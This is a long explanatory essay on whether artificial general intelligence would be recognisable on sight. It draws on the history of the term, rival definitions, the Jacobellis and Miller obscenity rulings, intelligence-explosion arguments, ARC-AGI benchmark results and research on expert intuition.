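# Would we know AGI when we see it? The case for a recognisable threshold, and the case against

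## What it means to know AGI when we see it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system roughly as capable as people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Unlike a program that can only play chess, an AGI could also draft a contract or learn a job its makers never had in mind. Several AI companies say they intend to build one, but the field has no agreed definition. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, an overview by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, gives the usual definition of a system that matches or exceeds human ability on the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but notes that definitions vary.

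Some people think the lack of a definition does no harm. In *2026: This is AGI*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital says it asked some leading researchers what they meant by the AGI they were trying to build. They answered that each of them had a definition, "but we'll know it when we see it", which Sequoia calls something of a mantra in the field. An investor's anecdote about unnamed researchers is weak evidence of how many people hold this view, but the technology writer Jasmine Sun has heard it too. In *agi (disambiguation)*, published on jasmi.news, Sun recalls a friend who dismissed the question in nearly the same words and added, "It's like that court case about obscenity."

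People who say we would know AGI when we see it think its arrival would be so unmistakable that nobody would need a rule to spot it. They may be right, but they are making several claims at once, and some of those could be true while others are false.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote the paper for a nanotechnology conference to warn that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would upset the military balance between great powers. He defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the human brain "in complexity and speed", reasons with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems had to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine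 or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious.

Gubrud also doubted there would be a moment when machines and people were equal. A machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably already exceed it, because it would never tire and would have fast calculation built in. Gubrud expected real systems to develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

The term spread from a different source, a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. Its working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel found this "too edgy" because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".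 Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel acknowledges that no real intelligence is totally general and that, outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means. He still preferred the term to "strong AI", which philosophers were already using for a thesis about minds, and which implied that a champion chess computer was "weak".

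Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives one reason other researchers wanted the term "AGI" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. In the late 1990s, many of them felt that the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, and they used the term to call for a return to the older goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a way of calling everyone else's work trivial. On either account, the term described a research programme, which doesn't need a defined point at which AGI has been achieved.

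The meaning of AGI has since changed. Mitchell says that when robots kept failing at tasks like folding laundry, people dropped physical skills from the usual definitions, until AGI came to mean doing what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. More recently, many have begun to use the term for machines far above the human level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objects that this confuses ability with generality. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In the same article, Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

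### Three families of definition

Sun has collected more than twenty definitions of AGI and related ideas. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort such definitions into three groups, by whether they concern a system's effect on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in controlled tests.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known definition of AGI by its effects: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition means looking at the economy. It doesn't assess the system by itself, because whether a system outperforms humans at work also depends on what people let it do. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no society will allow an AI to run large medical experiments on people, so no AI could do all of a medical researcher's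 job, however able it was.

Goertzel gave a definition from the second family when he was promoting the term. By his definition, an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves varied problems in varied settings, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. The first part is about what goes on inside the machine. The definition gives outsiders no way to check that part except by watching behaviour, which a quite different mechanism might also produce.

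*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from researchers at Google DeepMind, is the standard example for behaviour. It grades systems by how well they perform and, separately, by how wide a range of tasks they can handle. The grades run from "No AI" through "Emerging" and "Competent" up to "Superhuman". The paper places the ChatGPT of that time at "Emerging", meaning equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better, over a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves open which tasks belong in the test and how many a system must manage before it counts as general. A score alone also cannot show that the ability will carry over into ordinary work.

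### Justice Stewart and the film

The court case Sun's friend had in mind is *Jacobellis v. Ohio*. Officials in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, had prosecuted Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager, for showing Louis Malle's film *Les Amants* (*The Lovers*), and the state courts upheld his obscenity conviction. The US Supreme Court overturned it in 1964. Six justices found that the film was not obscene, but they could not agree on why. They wrote four opinions, none of which won the support of more than two justices, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*.

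Justice Potter Stewart wrote one of the short opinions in the Supreme Court case *Jacobellis v. Ohio*. He remarks that the Court had earlier faced the task of "trying to define what may be indefinable". He concludes that the Constitution lets states punish only hard-core pornography, but he declines to define that term and doubts he could ever do so intelligibly. He then writes, "But I know it when I see it ..."

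People who borrow Justice Stewart's phrase "I know it when I see it" usually drop the ending, in which he said that the film in the case did not qualify. Three of his colleagues would have upheld the conviction in the same case. Without a definition, it is easier to rule out one film, as Stewart did, than to name the first film that crosses the line. Similarly, anyone can say with confidence that a pocket calculator is not an AGI, but this tells us very little about whether they could pick out the first system that is one.

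Carried over to AI, Stewart's approach gives a *recognition criterion*, under which a system is AGI if competent observers judge it so on seeing it. This differs in kind from a definition, which states conditions that anyone can check, including people who dislike the result. Because the criterion has no stated conditions, nobody can apply it to a system that does not exist yet, and two competent observers who disagree have no text to consult. Somebody also has to decide which observers are competent.

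Still, there is a case for waiting to judge a machine until we see it. MIRI's *What is AGI?* points out that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars without a precise definition of either. Conditions set in advance can also turn out to be wrong. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", though they allowed that there might be some trick to it. As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring ultra-intelligent machines very close. Machines overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, but AGI plainly had not arrived. Someone who had waited to see the machine before judging it would have avoided that mistake.

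The researchers in Sequoia's story had definitions of AGI, but they predicted that the differences between those definitions would stop mattering once AGI appeared.

### Four claims in one sentence

"We will know it when we see it" is true only if four separate things are true, whether we define AGI first or wait until we see it.

The first is *sharpness*, meaning that the change from not-AGI to AGI is short, and large compared with ordinary progress. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, where an explosion left no doubt that the project had reached its goal. Sharpness alone could fail if AI improved in small public steps for twenty years, with no decisive year, while every expert agreed throughout on which systems qualified and which were borderline, and there was ample time to prepare. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to expect something like this. He said in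 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived.

*Visibility* is the claim that people outside the system and its developer can observe the change. Suppose a company's model leaps ahead in one training run. Everyone on the staff sees what they have and has months to prepare, but they keep the model in the building and the rest of the world notices nothing. Sun expects that announcing AGI would set off a fiercer argument if the model were internal-only, which seems likely, since most of the people arguing could not examine it.

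A further claim is *agreement*, that competent observers who see the same evidence will reach the same verdict. A model might make a sudden, public advance years before anyone had to act, and experts could still disagree about it. Half might call it AGI because it can do any office job, while half refuse because it cannot learn from experience as people do. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, described a milder case in IEEE Spectrum's *Will we know artificial general intelligence when we see it*. When a moderator asked her panel when AGI would come, one member said that it might never happen and another said that it already had. One panel is weak evidence, and those two may have meant different things by the word. If so, a recognition criterion gives them no way to find that out.

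Finally, *timeliness* means that the verdict comes early enough to act on. Even if the leap happened overnight, in public, and every expert was convinced by morning, the safeguards it called for might take a year to build. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt timeliness for another reason. They argue that the effects that make AGI important depend on how people go on to use a system, so we can only say in retrospect that a system was AGI.

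A historian could get by without timeliness, and perhaps without sharpness. The people who ask the question now mostly cannot.

### Who needs a verdict

Forecasters need an outcome that someone can later judge to have happened or not. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science as its test. This makes the outcome clear, but the test is narrower than what most people mean by AGI. In response to one debate over whether AGI was already here, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, said that it was not and called for clearer milestones regardless.

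Companies have tied promises and money to the word "AGI". OpenAI pledged in its charter that if another safety-conscious project with the right values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Recognising AGI on sight would not help here, because OpenAI would have to act before there was anything to see. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology. The two companies reportedly defined AGI as AI able to earn $100 billion in profits.

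OpenAI has since loosened these ties. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company published principles that put less weight on AGI than its charter had. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that no contractual trigger depended on the term any longer and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman was launching the model GPT-6 Astra that day, and *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he left users to decide whether it was AGI, which makes recognition the only criterion.

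Governments have begun to mention AGI in official strategies and policies. Mitchell warns that such policies could apply differently under different definitions, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks no single regulation could fit them all. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever sets the working definition also determines when people can say that AGI has arrived, which can change company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. Developers see new systems first, and they are seldom neutral about whether those systems are AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companies have "enormous incentives" to declare some near-future system AGI, and may lose a great deal if they never do. A company can write itself a lenient definition, but outsiders can challenge a written definition more easily than an impression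 that AGI has arrived.

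## The case that a real AGI would be unmistakable

If outsiders could see for themselves that AGI had arrived, they could ignore a company's announcement and the incentives behind it. People have given four reasons to expect this. Some think AGI would change the economy and science so much that nobody could miss it, and others think it would improve itself until it far surpassed people. Goertzel hoped for a single demonstration that would convince everybody. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can find an easy task that the machine fails. These reasons depend on different facts, so one can be wrong without weakening the others.

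### Effects too large to miss

If a machine can do most of the work that people do for pay, as OpenAI's charter requires, its arrival ought to show up in wages, output and the pace of discovery. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An AGI can do most work at least as well as people can.
2. Firms and laboratories will soon put such a system to work on a large scale.
3. This will change employment, output and scientific discovery far more than ordinary growth does.
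4. Everyone can see changes that large, whatever definition of AGI they prefer.
5. Therefore nobody could miss the arrival of AGI.

This argument is attractive because people don't have to agree about minds or tests. They can disagree about whether the machine understands what it is doing or is only a clever imitation, and still read the same unemployment figures.

The usual comparison is with the first nuclear explosion, though Narayanan and Kapoor reject it. They say the bomb was plain to see and had immediate effects, since nuclear weapons helped to end the Second World War and then reordered world politics. They think many people expect AGI to be as obvious and to have effects as immediate, but they don't expect either.

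The bomb was also less obvious than the comparison implies. The people who watched the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 knew at once that it had worked, but the army told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up, and the public learned the truth only after the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later. The physicists also had a definition of success, because they had known for years that they were trying to set off a nuclear chain reaction fast enough to explode.

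The argument from effects depends on sharpness, visibility and agreement, three of the four claims. The size of the effects is a reason to expect visibility and agreement, but sharpness is only assumed, in the word "soon". Suppose that AGI raised economic growth from 2% a year to 3%. After fifty years, output would be over 60% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is an enormous effect. But in any one year the extra growth would look like an ordinary boom, so there would be no year in which anyone saw AGI arrive.

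The argument gives no reason to think people would recognise AGI in time to prepare for it, because they can only see a system's effects once it is in wide use.

If AGI always brings upheaval, then someone who sees none after a reasonable wait can conclude that there is no AGI. But seeing an upheaval would not be enough to conclude that AGI caused it, because a few dozen narrow systems, each good at one common kind of office work, might put just as many people out of a job.

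### A machine that improves itself

The mathematician I. J. Good published the classic version of the second argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability.

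Good was writing about a machine far above the human level, whereas an AGI is only roughly at it. The missing step comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who addressed a NASA-sponsored symposium on the subject. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that if people can build a machine equal to themselves, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. Put together, the argument is:

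1. Soon after people build a machine as capable as themselves, they will be able to build a more capable one.
2. That machine will be better than people at designing machines.
3. It will therefore design a better machine, which will design a better one still, at shorter and shorter intervals.
4. Machines will soon leave people far behind.
5. Nobody could fail to notice this.
6. Therefore the arrival of AGI would be unmistakable.

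Vinge's argument, unlike the argument from effects, includes a reason to expect a sharp threshold. He compared the change with the rise of humans. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, but people can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between itself and people. Vinge thought the old rules might stop applying "in the blink of an eye", and said he would be surprised if the change came before 2005 or after 2030.

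The weak point is the claim that the intervals would keep getting shorter. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledges that many people have questioned Good's reasoning since 1965, and he treats the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment" (using intelligence to produce more intelligence) as an open problem.

In a toy model, a machine's ability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^p, where p measures how strongly ability speeds up further improvement. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which is the explosion that Good described. If p is less than 1, perhaps because the easy improvements run out, each doubling takes longer. If p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. An exponential curve rises by the same proportion in every period, so no point on it marks the start of an explosion,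 although Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway". Such growth would seem sudden to people only if the doubling time were short compared with the months or years they take to react.

Even if Good and Vinge were right about the explosion, people might not recognise the machine that started it. Vinge expected some warning signs, with machines taking over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas becoming commonplace in months rather than decades. But he thought the event that set off the explosion would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He had only analogies for what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, later.

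Vinge's story supports a weaker claim than people usually use it to support. An intelligence explosion would be unmistakable after it had happened, but the first AGI might have looked much like the model before it. Vinge also thought people could reach superhuman intelligence without building a separate AI, through ever closer links with computers and networks. He said this kind of progress mostly goes unrecognised, even by the people developing it.

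The argument assumes that people would see an intelligence explosion, but one could go on for a while inside one company's data centres before anyone outside noticed. Few people would still argue about whether machines had reached the human level once machines had far surpassed it. That agreement would again come too late, though. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Anyone who wants to make sure of that has to do so before the explosion, which they can't do if the explosion is what convinces them that AGI has arrived.

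### One convincing display

Goertzel was looking for something more modest, which he called an "AGI Sputnik moment" in a 2011 interview. LessWrong's wiki entry *AGI Sputnik Moment* defines this as a demonstration impressive enough to convince the public and private organisations that AGI is feasible. The Soviet Union had done the same for spaceflight in 1957, when it launched the first satellite and set off a race that brought years of government funding. Goertzel wanted a demonstration that would help him raise money for his own project, OpenCog. He thought the resulting investment, which need not come from governments, could put AGI research ahead of rival approaches such as simulating the brain.

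His argument can be written as follows:

1. Someone will publicly show a machine with impressive general abilities.
2. People who are not specialists will understand what they are seeing.
3. It will convince them, and people with money to invest, that AGI can be built.
4. Therefore one display could settle whether AGI is possible.

This conclusion is only that AGI is feasible, which is a weaker claim than that it has arrived. Sputnik convinced people that space travel was possible twelve years before anyone walked on the Moon. A demonstration could likewise persuade every investor that AGI can be built and leave them all thinking that nobody has built it yet. A Sputnik moment would show that AGI is unmistakable only if the machine on display were itself an AGI and the audience could tell, which is what people disagree about.

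The argument depends on people being able to observe the achievement for themselves. Radio amateurs around the world could pick up Sputnik's signal, but the audience for an AI product launch mostly has to trust the company. In Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026), Hu Zhe points out that OpenAI edited its demonstration clips. The company's own footnotes disclosed that one clip shortened an operation of almost three minutes to fifteen seconds. Hu does not accuse OpenAI of dishonesty, but adds that nearly all the favourable examples came from people who had early access to the model or worked with the company.

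Goertzel's argument also assumes that people will agree on what a display proves. A display covers only a few tasks, so it convinces people only if they believe that a machine that can do those tasks could do the rest as well. Chess shows that this belief can be badly wrong. LessWrong cites Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, as a Sputnik moment for *narrow* AI, but Newell in 1958 or Good in 1976 might have read much more into it.

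People may recognise AGI even without a sudden technical advance, because public opinion can jump when the technology has not. A company could make small improvements for two years without publishing any of them, then show the result in one afternoon. The audience would see a sudden leap, although the company's engineers had seen gradual progress.

Goertzel was more pessimistic about timing than people who borrow his idea tend to be. A Sputnik moment would come early enough for investors, but he and his co-author Joel Pitt thought it would be too late for regulators. They expected it to begin a period of very rapid development, after which any attempt at regulation would be futile or dangerous, so they wanted researchers to put more effort into AGI safety, especially open research, before it came.

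### No easy tasks left

In 2019 Chollet proposed a test that depends much less on the audience's impressions, a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People average about thirty seconds per puzzle. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to others does not help.

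Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December of that year, the company's o3 model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet had founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run contests on the puzzles, called this a genuine breakthrough but said o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), people will know that AGI is here when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

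The reasoning behind this rule, which we can call the exhaustion test, is roughly this:

1. An AGI can learn any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can.
2. So if ordinary people find a new task easy and a machine cannot do it, the machine is not an AGI.
3. If many people try to devise such a task and none of them can, no gap of that kind remains.
4. Therefore the machine is an AGI, and nobody who doubts this can point to an easy task that it fails.

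This is the only one of the four arguments that starts from a definition. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI by the ability to acquire skills as efficiently as people do. No single exam could cover every skill, but the exhaustion test is a way to apply the definition. It also gives the best reason to expect agreement, because instead of arguing, a doubter can invent a task and test both people and the machine on it in public.

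The test also doesn't need a sharp cutoff, because the supply of tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI could run out slowly. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, while ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, lasted about six months.

It is hard to tell when the supply of such tasks has run out. A single task is enough to show that a machine is not an AGI, but no number of failed attempts to create one shows that it is impossible. The testers may have lacked imagination or given up too soon. Chollet's rule sets no deadline for the search. It can therefore be used to show that a machine is not yet an AGI, but someone has to judge when one has arrived, much as Justice Stewart could rule out one film without saying where the line was.

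The verdict also depends on what counts as easy. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark if at least two finished it. It therefore describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, which is true of the testers as a group but not of most individuals.

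ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 people, reports results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. Across all 25 games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. If the foundation had kept only games that at least 80% of people could finish on their first try, just one of the 25 would have qualified. A stricter definition of "easy for people" would leave fewer tasks for AI to fail, so we would run out of tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI sooner, even if AI did not improve.

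The same study says "we do not yet have AGI" and presents its data as evidence. Five months later GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the benchmark, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The foundation still did not call the model AGI. This was consistent, because it had said from the start that a top score would not prove AGI, and because its games have fixed rules and goals that real life lacks. Astra may well fail some easy tasks outside that format.

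But the foundation is now considering how to test AI on recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which ordinary people do not find easy. A machine could pass the exhaustion test and still fail at both. If the foundation moves to such tasks because it can no longer find easy ones, then by its own 2024 rule AGI has arrived; otherwise, it has stopped applying the rule.

Even the people who design these tests find it hard to predict where the last gap between people and AI will be. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI to master a new game. But Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of the levels.

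Chollet's test works only if somebody outside the company can try the machine. In April 2025 OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it was releasing was not the version the foundation had tested, and the public cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself. The test could also recognise an AGI too late if it requires the machine to do every task that people find easy, because a machine could take over a great deal of work, or do a great deal of harm, while still failing a puzzle that a child could solve.

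### "If people still argue about it, it has not arrived"

If a real AGI would be unmistakable, the continuing argument over whether one exists looks like proof that none does. The summary at the top of Hu's essay, published a week after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, states outright that the extent of the disagreement shows AGI is not here, because the dispute should have disappeared if AI had really crossed the threshold.

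The argument from dispute relies on the contrapositive of the agreement claim. "If a system is AGI, competent observers will agree that it is" is logically equivalent to "if competent observers do not agree that a system is AGI, it is not". The argument is therefore exactly as good as the agreement claim and adds no support for it. Someone who expects experts to go on disagreeing about a real AGI has no reason to be persuaded by their current disagreement.

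The argument also depends on the conditions of the agreement claim, which real disputes often fail to meet. Many people who argue about a new model have never used it, or have used a weaker version. Dismissing anyone who still doubts a real AGI as incompetent would guarantee agreement only by excluding everyone who disagreed.

Hu's evidence of disagreement includes three answers that OpenAI's leaders gave within about ten days. Altman said the company was not quite at AGI but that before the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way to AGI. Brockman called AGI a spiritual concept. But Altman and Chen do not contradict each other, since a company that is 80% of the way to AGI has not reached it, and Brockman was declining to say whether OpenAI had.

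Hu's own explanation of the wider dispute is a bigger problem for the inference. Huxiu lists four incompatible standards: OpenAI looks at economic value, Chollet at how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind at a profile of separate mental abilities, and Anthropic at how much a system speeds up research. People who disagree because they use different standards will keep disagreeing as the machine improves, unless it meets all the standards at once. Hu even writes that AGI was never a fact to discover, but a standard that people have yet to agree on. If so, we can infer very little about the machine from the dispute.

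In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offered the opposite reading of the dispute, comparing progress towards AGI with a drive to the Bay Area. Travellers from the other side of the country don't need to say whether they mean San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose until they get close, because the road is the same for days. The arguments start when they have to choose. Similarly, friends planning a holiday in New York need only agree at first to buy plane tickets. Later they have to choose between Brooklyn and Broadway, and then pick a theatre, a show and seats. Once they are in Times Square, suggesting a trip to New York no longer helps them decide where to go.

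On this view, it hardly mattered which definition of AGI people had in mind as long as no machine came near to meeting any of them. Irving's comparison gives a reason to expect the differences between definitions to matter more as AGI gets closer. This is the reverse of what Sequoia's researchers predicted, at least for the period before AGI arrives.

We can compare the two readings using probabilities. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that AGI is far off, near, or already here. Suppose also that the chance of heated dispute over whether current systems qualify is 20% if AGI is far off, and 80% if it is near or here. These numbers are made up, but they fit Irving's picture. If this person sees such a dispute, they should lower the probability that AGI is far off from 33% to 11%, and raise each of the others to 44%. The summary of Hu's essay in effect sets the chance of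 dispute after arrival to zero, which would rule out "already here". That conclusion depends on the chance being zero, and the only support for this is the agreement claim.

An obvious objection to Irving's reading is that people can disagree about a vague idea however far away it is. Christians have disagreed for centuries about what the Second Coming will be like, and that doesn't show it is close. The travellers' arguments are informative because they change on the way, from whether to go west to which exit to take. The debate about AGI has changed similarly, as people who once argued about whether a machine could ever have general intelligence now argue about whether a particular product has it. Money may explain part of that change, though, since the contracts and valuations at stake give people a reason to fight over the word even if AGI is far away. And even if the change does mean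 that AGI is close, it doesn't show whether we have reached it, since travellers can argue about the right exit both before and after they pass it.

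## Judging without a definition: when is it reasonable?

AGI might arrive without an intelligence explosion, a famous demonstration or a jump in unemployment. On a more modest version of the recognition view, informed people could still examine a system and tell whether it qualified. This version doesn't require a sharp change, because people can judge each new system as it appears, even if it is only slightly better than the last. But it depends more heavily on agreement, because without an upheaval the only evidence that AGI has arrived is that competent observers think so.

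### Games, species and dogs

People recognise many things they can't define, so they may be able to recognise AGI without a definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein used the example of games in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Chess has a winner, but throwing a ball against a wall doesn't, and patience has only one player. Wittgenstein could find no feature common to all games, only overlapping similarities, as in a family where some relatives share a nose and others a way of walking. He called this *family resemblance*.

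The philosopher Bernard Suits later argued that games do have something in common. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Even if he was right, children could tell games from chores long before he published his definition, so they weren't relying on it.

Experts can also make judgements without a definition. Charles Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that no definition of "species" had satisfied all naturalists, yet every naturalist knew vaguely what the word meant. But Darwin also reported that in the most variable groups of British plants, one botanist counted 251 species and another only 112. Both would have agreed that oaks and daisies were different species, but they disagreed about how to divide similar plants, such as brambles.

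Goertzel applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in 2026. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, but people can usually tell living things from dead matter. A dog is alive and a rock is not, although viruses are unclear. Similarly, some systems could clearly be AGI and others clearly not, however we classify the ones in between.

This answers the objection that we need a definition before we can judge anything, but it helps less with the systems people argue about. Rocks don't gradually turn into dogs, but AI systems do gradually improve, and a series from the pocket calculator to an undoubted AGI may well include some systems that are as hard to classify as viruses. People argue most about the newest systems, where the unclear cases are likely to be.

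Biologists can also leave viruses unclassified. They know how a virus copies itself and how to vaccinate against it, and they would learn nothing more by calling it alive. Wittgenstein accepted that people can draw an exact boundary around a vague word for a special purpose. Writing contracts and laws is such a purpose, and American judges spent years trying to apply one vague word without an exact boundary.

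### What became of Stewart's phrase

Justice Stewart's "I know it when I see it" has had serious defenders, including the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, who argued in the Yale Law Journal in 1996 that intuition and emotion have a proper place in judging. The phrase is a good, honest account of how Stewart decided a case. It was less useful once nine justices had to decide many cases and others had to predict their rulings.

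Two of Stewart's colleagues saw the difficulty. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, Chief Justice Earl Warren asked who could define hard-core pornography "with any greater clarity" than obscenity. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the matter depended on how the material happened to strike jurors or judges, and ultimately a majority of the Court.

From 1967 the Court stopped trying to agree on a standard. If at least five justices, each applying their own test, thought the material in a case was not obscene, the Court reversed the conviction without explaining why. It decided 31 cases this way. This looks like a success for recognition, because judges with incompatible standards kept reaching the same verdict. Sequoia's researchers expect the same to happen with AGI.

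It was less of a success than it looks. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas believed that the government had no power to ban anything for obscenity, so they voted to reverse whatever the film contained. Douglas wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973) that he never looked at the material. Until Black left in 1971, the Court could therefore overturn a conviction if only three of the other seven justices found the material acceptable. All 31 cases, like Stewart's, also ended with the easier verdict, that something was *not* obscene.

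The Court abandoned the practice in June 1973. The case was about five brochures advertising sexually explicit books and a film, which arrived unrequested at a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager opened the envelope with his mother. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), Chief Justice Warren Burger complained that the old procedure had turned the Court into a board of censorship, "subjectively judging each piece of material brought before us". The majority replaced it with a written test. A work is obscene only if all of the following are true:

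- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
- It shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Courts still use this test. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* describes it as background to a 2025 case about age checks on pornographic websites. According to the free-speech organisation FIRE, the Court has limited the test to "hardcore pornography", which was Stewart's category. Stewart may have identified the right category, but the courts still wanted a written test for it.

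The test still requires a lot of judgement, since people disagree about what is patently offensive and what has serious value. But it specifies which features the two sides should argue about. It also specifies whose standards count, which the recognition criterion for AGI does not.

Stewart did not support the new test. On the same day he joined Justice William Brennan's dissent in *Paris Adult Theatre*, another obscenity case. Brennan had written the Court's 1957 definition of obscenity and had now given up on it. He quoted Stewart's phrase and said that although the justices had assumed they would know obscenity when they saw it, they were "manifestly unable to describe it in advance". He concluded that nobody could define obscenity clearly enough for the law to ban it outright. In his experience almost every case was "marginal", and no one could be certain that a work was obscene until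 five justices had said so.

Brennan was dissenting, so his view did not become law, and he left open whether states could protect children and unwilling adults. Still, nine years after *Jacobellis*, Stewart had joined an opinion that treated knowing it on sight as too little to justify a general ban. Joining it did not require him to change his mind about *The Lovers*. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he later lamented that the phrase might become his epitaph.

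Brennan's main reason was that people must be able to know beforehand what a law forbids. Ordinary conversation about AGI has no such requirement, because no one is punished for misusing the word. But if the law required a company to stop training once it reached AGI, the company would need to know in advance what counts as AGI. The U.S. Supreme Court could at least settle a disagreement by vote. No institution has that authority over the word "AGI", so competent observers could disagree indefinitely.

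### When intuition deserves trust

The justices disagreed partly about values, such as how much offence a free society should put up with. Judging a machine's abilities is more like medical diagnosis, where experts often know things they can't put into words. The best-known account of when to believe them comes from Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of experts such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his showing how often intuition goes wrong.

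Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation acts as a cue, and the cue calls up information from memory. They conclude that such a judgement is skilled only under two conditions:

- The environment contains valid cues, meaning features with a stable connection to whatever the person is trying to judge.
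- The person has had enough chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and unequivocal.

Neither condition requires a definition. In their example, a small child uses valid cues to recognise a dog but can't say what those cues are.

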